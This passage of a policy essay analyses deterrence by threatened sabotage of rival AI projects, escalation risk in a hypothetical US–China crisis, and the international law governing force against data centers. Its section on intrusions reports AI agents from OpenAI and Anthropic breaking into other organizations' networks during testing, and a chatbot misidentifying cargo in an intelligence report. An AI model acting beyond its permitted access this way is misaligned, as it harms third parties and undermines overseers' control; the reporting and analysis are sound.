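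Covert sabotage of AI projects seems to fit the paradox, but only while both sides trust their nuclear arsenals to survive. The American and Chinese teams in the tabletop exercises described earlier often sabotaged each other, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply. But a government that thought a rival's superintelligence could soon disarm it would not trust its arsenal to survive, so sabotage could become common just as the nuclear balance that had kept it limited was weakening.

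#### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling studied how states use the risk of accidents. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recounts Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since the fire would kill both. But each can frighten the other into giving way by acting in ways that make a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

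A state could use the risk of unintended war to enforce an AI ceiling. For example, China could respond to an American project by putting its forces on alert or disrupting a data center near an air base. American leaders would then have to worry that the crisis might escalate, even if China never threatened nuclear war.

How much risk a government should accept depends on what it would lose by giving way. If giving way costs *L*, war costs *W*, and standing firm otherwise costs nothing, the government does better to stand firm as long as:

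chance of war < L / W

If a government values a border dispute at 10 and the harm from war at 1,000, the highest risk of war worth accepting to win the dispute is 1 percent. If it thinks a rival's superintelligence would do it 500 units of harm, the limit for preventing that rises to 50 percent. The belief that makes MAIM's threats credible therefore also makes leaders willing to run much greater risks. Several small risks can also add up to a large one, since five steps that each carry a 2 percent chance of accidental war have a combined risk of almost 10 percent.

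The danger of war also changes the game that Root used to predict mutual sabotage. In the invented payoffs given earlier, each country got 3 if neither sabotaged the other and 1 if both did. A country that sabotaged alone got 4, and its victim got 0. Suppose mutual sabotage instead leads to a war that costs each side 10. A country that expects to be sabotaged now does better to put up with it, for 0, than to join in, for −10. If *q* is the chance that the rival will sabotage, sabotage is the better choice only if:

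4(1 − q) − 10q > 3(1 − q)

This holds if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The game has become Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver gains by convincing the other that he can't swerve. A government can make a similar commitment by publicly announcing a red line, because backing down would then embarrass it. If both governments do this, they may end up at war.

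### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose that in a few years a Chinese developer has taken the lead, and American spies read messages suggesting that it will begin an intelligence recursion within three months. Washington could stop at espionage, the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, if an inspection or a very convincing explanation showed that people would still supervise the research. If Chinese security staff discovered the spying, Beijing could treat it as routine, provided it could tell that the spies had left nothing harmful behind.

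Washington gets no such reassurance, so it moves to covert sabotage and spoils several training runs. The developer loses three weeks, blames a software fault and postpones the recursion. American officials see the delay but can't tell whether Beijing is conceding or the developer is only making repairs. They could stop the sabotage if Beijing called off the recursion. Secrecy has made Beijing less likely to retaliate, but it also means Beijing doesn't know that anyone has attacked the project, or what would end the attacks.

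When the developer sets a new date, American hackers black out its main data center, and diplomats privately tell Beijing why. The demand is now clear, but the blackout has also cut communications at a military headquarters on the same power grid. Chinese leaders could pause the project for a month and negotiate, but they are not sure enough that the headquarters was not the real target. Washington does not promise to hold off further attacks during a pause because it cannot check that the chips would be idle. China disrupts several American data centers in reply and moves its project to a better-protected site.

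Washington now thinks that it has only weeks left and that hacking won't work again. It launches conventional missiles at the new site and tells Beijing the target and the type of warhead. While the missiles are in the air, Chinese leaders must decide whether to believe this. They could still limit their reply to one comparable target if they knew that no second wave was coming. Washington could accept that reply as the end of the exchange if it knew that the project had stopped. Iran's warning before it attacked an American base in Qatar in 2025 suggests that governments can show restraint even after missiles have hit their territory.

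But the developer keeps copies of its AI model, and more chips, at other sites. In the earlier model of military strikes, causing a long delay required attacks on dozens of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues place a large-scale attack on many data centers on the top rung of their ladder, broader hostilities. Stopping a big project might therefore take more than a single strike, and a campaign strong enough to do it would already be a war. China might attack the bases that launched the missiles, and the United States might then attack Chinese launchers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. China would stop there only if it believed that the United States was not trying to disarm it.

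This crisis escalates in four steps, from espionage to broader hostilities. If each step had a 30 percent chance of leading to the next, fewer than one such crisis in a hundred would reach broader hostilities. At 60 percent, about 13 in a hundred would. Washington repeatedly needs to know whether the project has stopped, and not knowing could block several ways of ending the crisis. An inspection arrangement made beforehand would therefore help at almost every step.

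### When only missiles are left

Very strong cyber defenses would rule out the cyberattacks that come before missile strikes in this crisis, leaving missiles as the only way to sabotage a rival's project. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government wrongly believes that a certain data center is training its rival's most advanced model, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its projects. The government fires missiles at the building and risks nuclear war over a mistake. Strong cyber defenses also keep out spies, so a government left with only this most dangerous option would have the least information about its target.

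Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger of war could arise even if defenses were imperfect, as long as cyberattacks did too little damage to the project that most worried a rival.

Losing the mild options could also make a government do nothing. In the crisis above, getting from espionage to missiles takes three steps, so if each has a 30 percent chance of happening, 2.7 percent of such crises would end in missile strikes. Suppose hacking became useless and the government had to choose between missiles and restraint. Strikes would be almost four times as common as before if it chose missiles one time in ten, but rarer than before if it chose them one time in a hundred. Leaders who believed their country's survival was at stake would be the most likely to choose missiles, and MAIM assumes that leaders will believe this.

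Keeping security weak so that rivals can see into a project would also make theft easier. Agreeing on inspections before defenses improve is safer, because a government that can no longer hack a project would still have a way to learn what is inside.

### Blaming the wrong state

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the United States to seize a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*,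 armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as a more concrete danger than rogue AI. The title may overstate the danger, since CNN relied on unnamed sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and nobody knows how China would have responded to the seizure of one ship. The case did not involve data centers, but it did involve a false claim about forbidden weapons work, the kind of claim that could trigger a maiming attack. The official format made weak evidence look solid, and a late check prevented the operation. A government rushing to strike before a recursion began might skip such a check.

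#### Intrusions by a laboratory's own agents

AI agents can also attack other organizations without a government's order. As Biddle notes, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their software had unexpectedly broken into other organizations' networks during testing. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

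None of these incidents is known to have caused an international crisis, so any lesson drawn from them about such a crisis is an inference. Suppose hundreds of AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese cloud company during a dispute over AI. Chinese investigators would see a large, coordinated attack coming from the United States. For the first week, American officials might honestly deny any knowledge of it. If they then explained that a test had gone wrong, Beijing would have reason to doubt them, because a guilty government could offer the same excuse.

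A developer whose agents had misbehaved before might blame them for damage caused by sabotage, and so miss a rival's warning. A third country might sabotage a project in the hope that its two rivals would blame each other. Untraceable sabotage may still deter developers, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but an angry government could retaliate against the wrong state after an attack.

### Proposed safeguards

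#### Stated ladders

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of a war. This would help most with overt attacks, since a state can hardly announce covert ones. The target may also rank the actions on the ladder differently from the attacker. For example, the CNAS report raises the hope that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but this is hard to reconcile with the American nuclear policy of 2018.

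Everyone involved would also have to know the rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat a warning from nuclear history that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy said something similar during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. In a dispute over AI, a company might begin a forbidden training run because nobody had told its engineers about a diplomatic promise.

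#### Remote data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with their missile silos during the Cold War. An attack would then kill fewer people, which would probably reduce the pressure to retaliate. But the proposal would not help with data centers already built near cities, or protect distant customers from losing their banking or hospital software.

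Building data centers in remote areas could also make an attack more tempting. A leader who would never bomb a suburb might consider bombing a building in a desert. Countries also keep missiles in remote regions. Inner Mongolia, for example, has both Huawei's Horinger data center and a field of missile silos that researchers found in satellite images in 2021. Missiles heading for a data center near such a field could look like an attack on China's nuclear forces. Planners should therefore keep data centers away from nuclear bases as well as cities.

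#### Restraint in hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues take the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a model for formal understandings not to fortify AI projects. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two anti-missile sites each, which they cut to one in 1974. Each side relied largely on its own satellites to check the other, which could see the radars because they were enormous and took years to build. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

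A ban on burying large data centers could work similarly, since satellites can see major excavations. But the treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, whereas a ban on hardening would leave an AI project exposed to a first strike. The ban would give rivals less reason to rush to attack before a project became invulnerable, but they would still be tempted to attack one that was winning.

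The ban would also be easiest to verify for exposure to missiles, where it helps least. Satellites can confirm that a data center is still exposed to missiles, but not that it is still exposed to hackers. If developers obeyed the ban while steadily improving their cybersecurity, rival states would lose their milder options and be left with missile strikes.

#### Crisis channels

On September 25, 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

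An incident channel suits the case of the stray agents. An American official could tell Beijing about an intrusion before Chinese investigators found it, and offer evidence that it was an accident. But Washington can report only what it knows, and OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents, so laboratories would need to report such incidents to Washington at once. Beijing would also have to answer, and to believe the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that officials had used for many small incidents would be more likely to work in a large one.

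### Whether the race itself is to blame

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They argue that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". If so, stated escalation ladders and inspections would reduce an existing danger.

The reply is right about the motive for war, because a government that feared domination by a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage even if no one had published a theory of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticize both racing and MAIM, agree that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. They say they can't determine whether racing or MAIM would raise it more.

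But some of the dangers come from measures that MAIM would add. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks against AI projects, which would probably lead states to break into more networks during peacetime. Public red lines make it harder for leaders to back down. Keeping projects exposed also preserves the option of attacking them.

Whether MAIM makes war less likely overall depends largely on how many races it prevents. Suppose that without it there is an 80 percent chance of an all-out race, and that such a race leads to war 10 percent of the time. The chance of war is then 8 percent. Suppose MAIM halves the chance of a race but raises the chance that a race leads to war to 15 percent, and brings a 3 percent chance of war even if nobody races:

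0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3% = 7.8%

The two risks are nearly equal. If MAIM cut the chance of a race only to 60 percent, the chance of war would rise to 10.2 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the reply needs evidence both that races are dangerous and that threats prevent them.

The reply also depends on a race already being under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. Threats made under those conditions could help start one. Their description fits late 2026 less well, when Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Kluth).

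The total risk of war also grows with the length of the standoff. A 2 percent yearly risk adds up to about 6 percent over three years and 18 percent over ten. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it would be, but think eventual escalation is quite plausible if the rivals don't reduce their threats to each other.

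## When enforcement becomes war in law

A missile strike on a foreign data center could start an armed conflict in law even if neither government called it a war. The main questions in international law are whether a state has threatened or used force, whether its action amounts to an armed attack, and whether an exception covers it. The answers affect the crisis itself as well as how it is later judged, because the victim of an armed attack may lawfully respond with force and ask its allies to join in.

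### The ban on force and on threats

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because this covers threats, a deterrence policy raises a legal question as soon as a government declares it.

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, said in an opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. The court's examples include threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Threatening missile strikes to make a country give up a line of AI research comes close to that description. The opinion is advisory, but the judges unanimously found that a nuclear threat must satisfy the UN Charter, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear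 Weapons*.

The court did not outlaw deterrence in general. A government may announce that it will defend itself against an attack, provided the defense would be lawful. MAD, which threatens only retaliation, fits this description more easily than MAIM.

Publishing an escalation ladder that includes missile strikes would probably breach the Charter if the strikes themselves would. This is a problem for MAIM's advice that states should publish their red lines. Its proponents wrote in TIME that the United States "must make clear" its position on destabilizing projects. A government could avoid the problem by announcing only measures short of force, such as export bans, or by promising to act "consistently with international law", but either would leave a rival less certain of what it risked.

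### Self-defense and the *Caroline* test

Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The International Court of Justice has said that the defense must be necessary and proportionate, and that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful. A government therefore could not lawfully bomb a rival merely to punish it for a training run that had already ended.

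Training an AI model is not an armed attack on a rival state. A state that used force to stop the training would therefore have to claim a right to defend itself before an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether that right exists. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter strictly and conclude that a state must wait until an attack has at least begun. Others argue that the Charter preserved an older customary right to stop an attack that is about to happen.

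The classic test for that older right comes from a dispute over a raid in 1837. American sympathizers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. A force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it toward the falls. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

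Webster's formula requires necessity, imminence and proportionality. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Tribunal used the formula to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The test is strict enough that scholars still dispute whether the raid that prompted it would pass, as *The Merits of the Case* recounts.

Some governments and lawyers now favor a looser idea of imminence, under which a state may act at its last real chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. Supporters developed this argument mainly for terrorism and weapons that give little warning. It suits MAIM better than Webster's wording does, since a state that struck a rival's AI project could argue that the project would soon have been beyond its reach. But the rival must still be preparing an attack.

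### What the Security Council could authorize

The other exception is authorization by the Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but no armed attack is necessary. It can then order sanctions and, if it considers them inadequate, authorize military action. The Council has treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace, so it could treat an uncontrolled AI project the same way.

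The UN Charter normally keeps the United Nations out of a country's domestic affairs, which would include most AI research, but it makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement. Members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a capability ceiling that the Council imposed could bind even countries that had refused to sign an AI treaty.

A UN Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on ways to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to exceed a ceiling, could therefore each veto a strike on their own data centers, though the Council could enforce the ceiling against almost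 every other country.

### Four kinds of attack

The rules bear differently on the methods that MAIM and its rivals propose.

| Attack | Is it a use of force? | Most plausible defense | Main weakness of that defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tampering with a training run | Probably not | A response to a broken treaty | Without a treaty, the target may have broken no rule |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably | Self-defense | The target has not launched or prepared an attack |
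| Missile strike by one state | Yes | Self-defense | The same, and milder measures may still be available |
| Missile strike under a treaty | Yes, unless the target consents | Consent, or Security Council authorization | Non-members have not consented, and a permanent member can veto |

#### Covert tampering

The best-known guide to the law on cyberattacks is the *Tallinn Manual*, which international experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. The manual, whose second edition appeared in 2017, is not a treaty, and governments are free to disagree with it. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. It also lists factors that governments are likely to consider, including how severe and direct the harm is and whether the operation has a military character.

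Corrupting a training run would probably fall below this threshold, because it destroys work but leaves the chips intact. A few governments might set the threshold lower. France said in 2019 that an operation could be a use of force without causing physical damage, and the Netherlands said that year that it could not rule out counting an operation with very serious financial or economic effects. A campaign that crippled a national industry might therefore qualify, though setting one company back three weeks hardly would.

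An act short of force can still be illegal. States may not coerce each other over matters each has a right to decide for itself, and sabotage meant to make a government abandon its AI policy fits that description quite well. Many governments also hold that damaging computers in another country violates its sovereignty. Britain denies that a separate rule of this kind exists for cyberspace, which leaves it more room to act.

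A treaty could give a state legal grounds for some sabotage. If one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if not for that breach. They must be proportionate, aim to restore compliance, and stop short of force. Tampering with a training run that exceeded an agreed limit might meet those conditions. In an informal standoff, the target would have crossed only its rival's red line, which creates no legal duty by itself. The same sabotage is therefore easier to defend legally under a treaty like the one MIRI proposes than under the simplest form of MAIM.

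#### Destructive cyberattack

If a cyberattack burned out a data center's chips, the use of code instead of explosives would make little legal difference. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely count as uses of force. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but were divided on whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

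A blackout is harder to classify because the answer depends on effects the attacker would learn only afterwards. If power returned within a day and nothing broke, the blackout might count as serious interference but not force. The case for calling it force would be much stronger if it stopped hospital equipment and patients died.

The victim's right to retaliate is also in dispute. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that a state that suffers a lesser use of force may not respond with force on its own authority. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force may justify self-defense. In a 2021 position paper, China urged prudence in applying the law of war to cyberspace, partly to prevent escalation.

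If Chinese hackers destroyed 2 percent of the chips at an American site, Washington could claim a legal right to respond with missiles, provided the response was necessary and proportionate. Beijing could call the missiles the first armed attack. MAIM's proponents want rivals to agree on which responses are mild and which are severe. Existing law doesn't provide that agreement because the two governments interpret it differently.

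#### A missile strike by one state

A strike on a data center would be a use of force on any reading of the law, and almost certainly an armed attack. Without Security Council authorization, the attacker's only legal defense would be that the rival's project amounted to an imminent attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat" to its existence. But they also expect an intelligence recursion to leave rivals plenty of time to respond. This weakens the legal claim of self-defense, because a government with months to act has a moment for deliberation, and an escalation ladder gives it a choice of means.

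A government that had tried talks, sanctions and cyberattacks could argue more convincingly that only missiles were left, which could help it show necessity. But it would still have to show what attack the missiles prevented. Finishing a model would not be an attack, and the model's owner might use it for medicine, or for weapons that the owner never fired. Under the looser "last chance" test, the attacker's case is strongest if it has evidence that the rival has decided to disarm or conquer it, and if little time remains to stop the project that would make this possible.

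Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. If it does, no single step would give a country absolute power over others, so it would also be hard to say when force became necessary.

A claim of self-defense also depends on the quality of the evidence. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that it had attacked Iranian oil platforms in self-defense, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attacks it cited. The burden of proof was on the state that had used force. A government acting on the kind of alarm described earlier, with a 30 percent chance of a real breach, would have a much weaker case.

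#### A strike authorized by treaty

A government can consent to foreign military action on its territory, as governments often do when they invite help against rebels. Force that a state has freely accepted does not violate its independence. It is less clear whether a state can consent to a strike years in advance, before anyone knows its target.

The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent for states consenting to intervention in advance. It gives the organization a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The African Union has never sent troops under this provision against a government's wishes, so the advance consent is untested.

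MIRI's draft agreement, under which members promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression, also relies on advance consent. Its critics could cite Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. If advance consent is invalid, the treaty can't authorize the use of force. Many lawyers would also say that consent must still exist when the aircraft arrive. A government that closed its airspace and told them to turn back would plainly have withdrawn its consent, even if doing so broke its promise.

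Advance consent might be more useful in a less dramatic case. If a company in a member state were hiding a forbidden cluster, the state's government might welcome foreign help to seize the chips, and the treaty would already have set the terms.

A treaty can't bind a country that has refused to join it, an old rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restates. A strike by treaty members on a non-member's data center would need the same legal justification as a strike by a single state. Support from a hundred governments might make the strike look fairer, but the UN Charter does not let a large group of states authorize force by itself. Even regional organizations need the Security Council's approval for enforcement action.

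The UN Security Council offers the best legal route for enforcing a treaty that caps AI capabilities. If all five permanent members joined the treaty, they could ask the Council to declare that forbidden training runs threaten the peace, and they would need only four more votes to authorize force against a country outside the treaty. This would work against a small country with a secret cluster, but a permanent member that left the treaty could still veto the use of force against itself.

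The Vienna Convention also voids any treaty that one side obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A government pushed into an AI agreement by an unlawful threat to bomb data centers could later argue that the agreement had never bound it. Economic pressure would not have this effect, so it would be a safer basis for a lasting agreement.

### How governments have received preventive claims

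Legal texts leave room for argument, and governments' reactions to past attacks show which arguments they accept. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defense against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council rejected that claim twelve days later. In Resolution 487, which passed unanimously with American support, the Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such attacks "or threats thereof". It also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

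The resolution also described the raid as a serious threat to the IAEA's whole system of inspections. The same concern would apply if a state bombed an AI data center that inspectors were already visiting. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation. An attacker that cared only about destroying the reactor might have found the condemnation easy to accept.

Later reactions were less uniform. Few governments protested when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and the Security Council adopted no resolution against the strike. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which gave other governments little reason to defend it. Their silence is weak evidence that they thought the strike lawful, because Israel offered no public legal argument for them to accept or reject.

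In June 2025 Israel justified its attack on Iran by citing the danger of an Iranian nuclear bomb, and the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China and Russia condemned the strikes as violations of the UN Charter. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn any of the countries involved.

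Many international lawyers thought Israel's claim of self-defense failed. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued that Israel had not shown that Iran, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon, had decided to attack it with one. The American intelligence assessment that Iran was not building a bomb made Israel's claim harder to defend. Some lawyers who sided with Israel argued instead that the two countries had been in an armed conflict since their missile exchanges in 2024. If so, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent.

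That argument would not help the United States or China, because they are not at war with each other. It was also harder to claim that Iran would soon have a bomb when the second round of strikes began in February 2026, since Iran had apparently not resumed enrichment. But the second war had wider aims, so reactions to it reveal less about how governments view attacks on a weapons program.

Governments now invoke Article 51 far more often, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the United Nations. Frequent claims may gradually loosen the rule if other states accept them. The mixed reaction in 2025 suggests that a powerful country with allies can now make a preventive claim without formal condemnation. It does not suggest that most governments consider such claims lawful. China rejected the argument in Iran's case, so it would have some trouble using it against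 an American AI project.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Even a lawful war does not make every data center a lawful target. The law of armed conflict applies from the first strike and governs how states fight, regardless of whether they had the right to use force. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies that law to the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf without addressing whether Iran had a right to use force there.

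An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian and protected from attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the same test to data centers that serve both soldiers and civilians.

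A data center that runs an army's targeting software would easily qualify as a military objective. The site itself must be in military use or reserved for it, so it would not be enough that its owner has a contract with the army or that the site once trained a model that soldiers now run elsewhere. The attacker's expected advantage must also be real and perceptible, not speculative.

This is a problem for MAIM, whose main target is a research project that might produce dangerous weapons later. If a private company is training a general model and the army has no firm plan to use it, the military advantage of destroying the site is largely hypothetical. The attacker would have a stronger legal case if the government took over the project for military research. The nationalization described earlier would help a country recover from a strike, but it could also make the country's remaining data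 centers easier to attack lawfully.

#### Doubt and secrecy

The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Gulf sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy operations. Just Security points out that an attacker must establish that role before it fires. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that the Guards asserted that the sites did support the enemy, which is easier to defend. No public evidence shows that any army was using the sites.

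Secrecy makes such judgments difficult. The Intercept (2026) reports that, according to Google, the Pentagon uses both the company's ordinary public cloud and smaller networks cut off from the internet. An outsider can't easily tell whether a given server holds a student's homework or air force research. An enemy that mistakes a civilian server for a military one may hit civilians, but if it always presumes that servers are civilian, it may leave an important military site alone.

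#### Harm to civilians

An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an army uses a tenth of the servers in a building and businesses use the rest. Just Security describes two views on whether damage to the business servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count that damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts it, and holds that the attacker must also consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

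Under both views, harm to people in and near the building counts, as does foreseeable harm farther away. If a strike cut off a hospital's software and patients died, those deaths would count, but customers' loss of access to their bank accounts would not. Services at Amazon's Emirati sites were still disrupted eleven days after the attack, long enough for an outage to cause more than inconvenience. But an attacker can weigh only the harm it can foresee, and data center operators seldom reveal whom they serve.

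Backups reduce the military advantage of a strike. If an army can get the same data from another site within minutes, destroying one building achieves little, and less civilian harm is enough to make the attack excessive. Likewise, a strike that an AI developer could recover from in a few weeks would be harder to justify than one that delayed the project for years.

Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians by keeping military work away from civilian services, for instance in separate buildings. If AI developers separated research that might provoke an attack from their civilian services, they would protect their customers and make the target easier for a rival's lawyers to assess.

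### Who would be the aggressor?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND charge that threatened sabotage is coercive by calling it self-defense. They also claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". If they are right, a state that sabotages a rival's pursuit of dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

The claim that building an AI above the ceiling is an act of war is very hard to sustain under current law. "Act of war" is an older phrase that the UN Charter doesn't use, and Article 51 ties the right of self-defense to an armed attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists invasions, bombardments and blockades, but not the development of a powerful weapon. The International Court of Justice went further in the Nicaragua case, holding that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A country that has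 signed no AI treaty is therefore generally free to build the most capable system it can.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument about survival, but it applies only to a state that is already entitled to defend itself. In its 1996 opinion, the court could not decide whether nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense that put a state's very existence at stake. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. If the court would not rule out even nuclear weapons for a state facing destruction, a conventional strike on a data center might seem modest, but the court did not treat a fear of future weakness as an armed attack.

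The danger of losing control of AI supports a different complaint. The International Court of Justice has recognized that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. By analogy, a government that let a company run a reckless experiment with worldwide consequences might be breaking a duty to every other country. Such a breach would strengthen demands for inspections and might justify countermeasures, but it would not justify bombing, because countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force.

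A government's stated intentions could affect whether its rivals can claim self-defense. If it announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm them, the announcement might itself be an illegal threat, and their claim would become more plausible as the project neared completion. A promise of peaceful use would weaken their claim, even if they had good reason to doubt the promise. A racing state therefore has a legal motive to profess peaceful intentions, whatever it plans to do.

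Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The promise would be the main form of reassurance in a broader strategy that also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and making society more resilient to AI's dangers. It would add little in law, because the UN Charter already forbids such bombing. Its value would be political, because each government would be rejecting in advance the loose theories of self-defense it might otherwise use, and would find breaking the promise more embarrassing than stretching Article 51.

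### Lawful force, legitimate force and private violence

Someone can accept that a strike would be illegal and still think it would be right. In 1999, without the UN Security Council's authorization, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. An independent commission later concluded that the campaign was illegal, but that it was legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing ended the oppression of most of Kosovo's people. If a training run were very likely to kill everyone, few people would think that a Security Council veto should prevent a strike.

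The Kosovo argument depended on abuses that journalists and refugees were reporting at the time. A government that bombed an AI project would be citing a catastrophe that had not happened, and much of its evidence would be secret. If the strike succeeded, nobody could check whether the catastrophe would have occurred. Other states could also use the same excuse, as Russia did when it cited Kosovo to defend its annexation of Crimea in 2014. A claim of legitimacy would be stronger if the attacker had accepted the same ceiling itself, shown its evidence to neutral governments and tried to persuade the Security Council first. CNAS's one-sided option would fail the first condition.

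The shift in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect could eventually change the law, if states acted on a new rule and others accepted it as binding. But a handful of worried governments could not rewrite the ban on aggressive force for themselves, because states regard it as one of the few rules that allow no exceptions by private agreement.

None of these arguments applies to violence by individuals, which Yudkowsky also rejects. The Charter's exceptions apply only to states and the Security Council. A person who attacked a data center or its staff would be committing an ordinary crime, however sincere their fear of AI. They also couldn't offer what might make a state's use of force legitimate, such as a rule announced in advance, a chance to comply, or a government answerable for mistakes.

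A state can't escape its obligations by hiring private attackers. If it directed a criminal gang to sabotage a foreign laboratory, it would be responsible for what the gang did. If it merely failed to stop hackers who acted on their own, it might have breached a duty to prevent harm, but the victim would have much less basis for treating the intrusion as an attack by that state. The victim's right to respond with force could depend on which of these happened, and an investigator might need weeks to find out.
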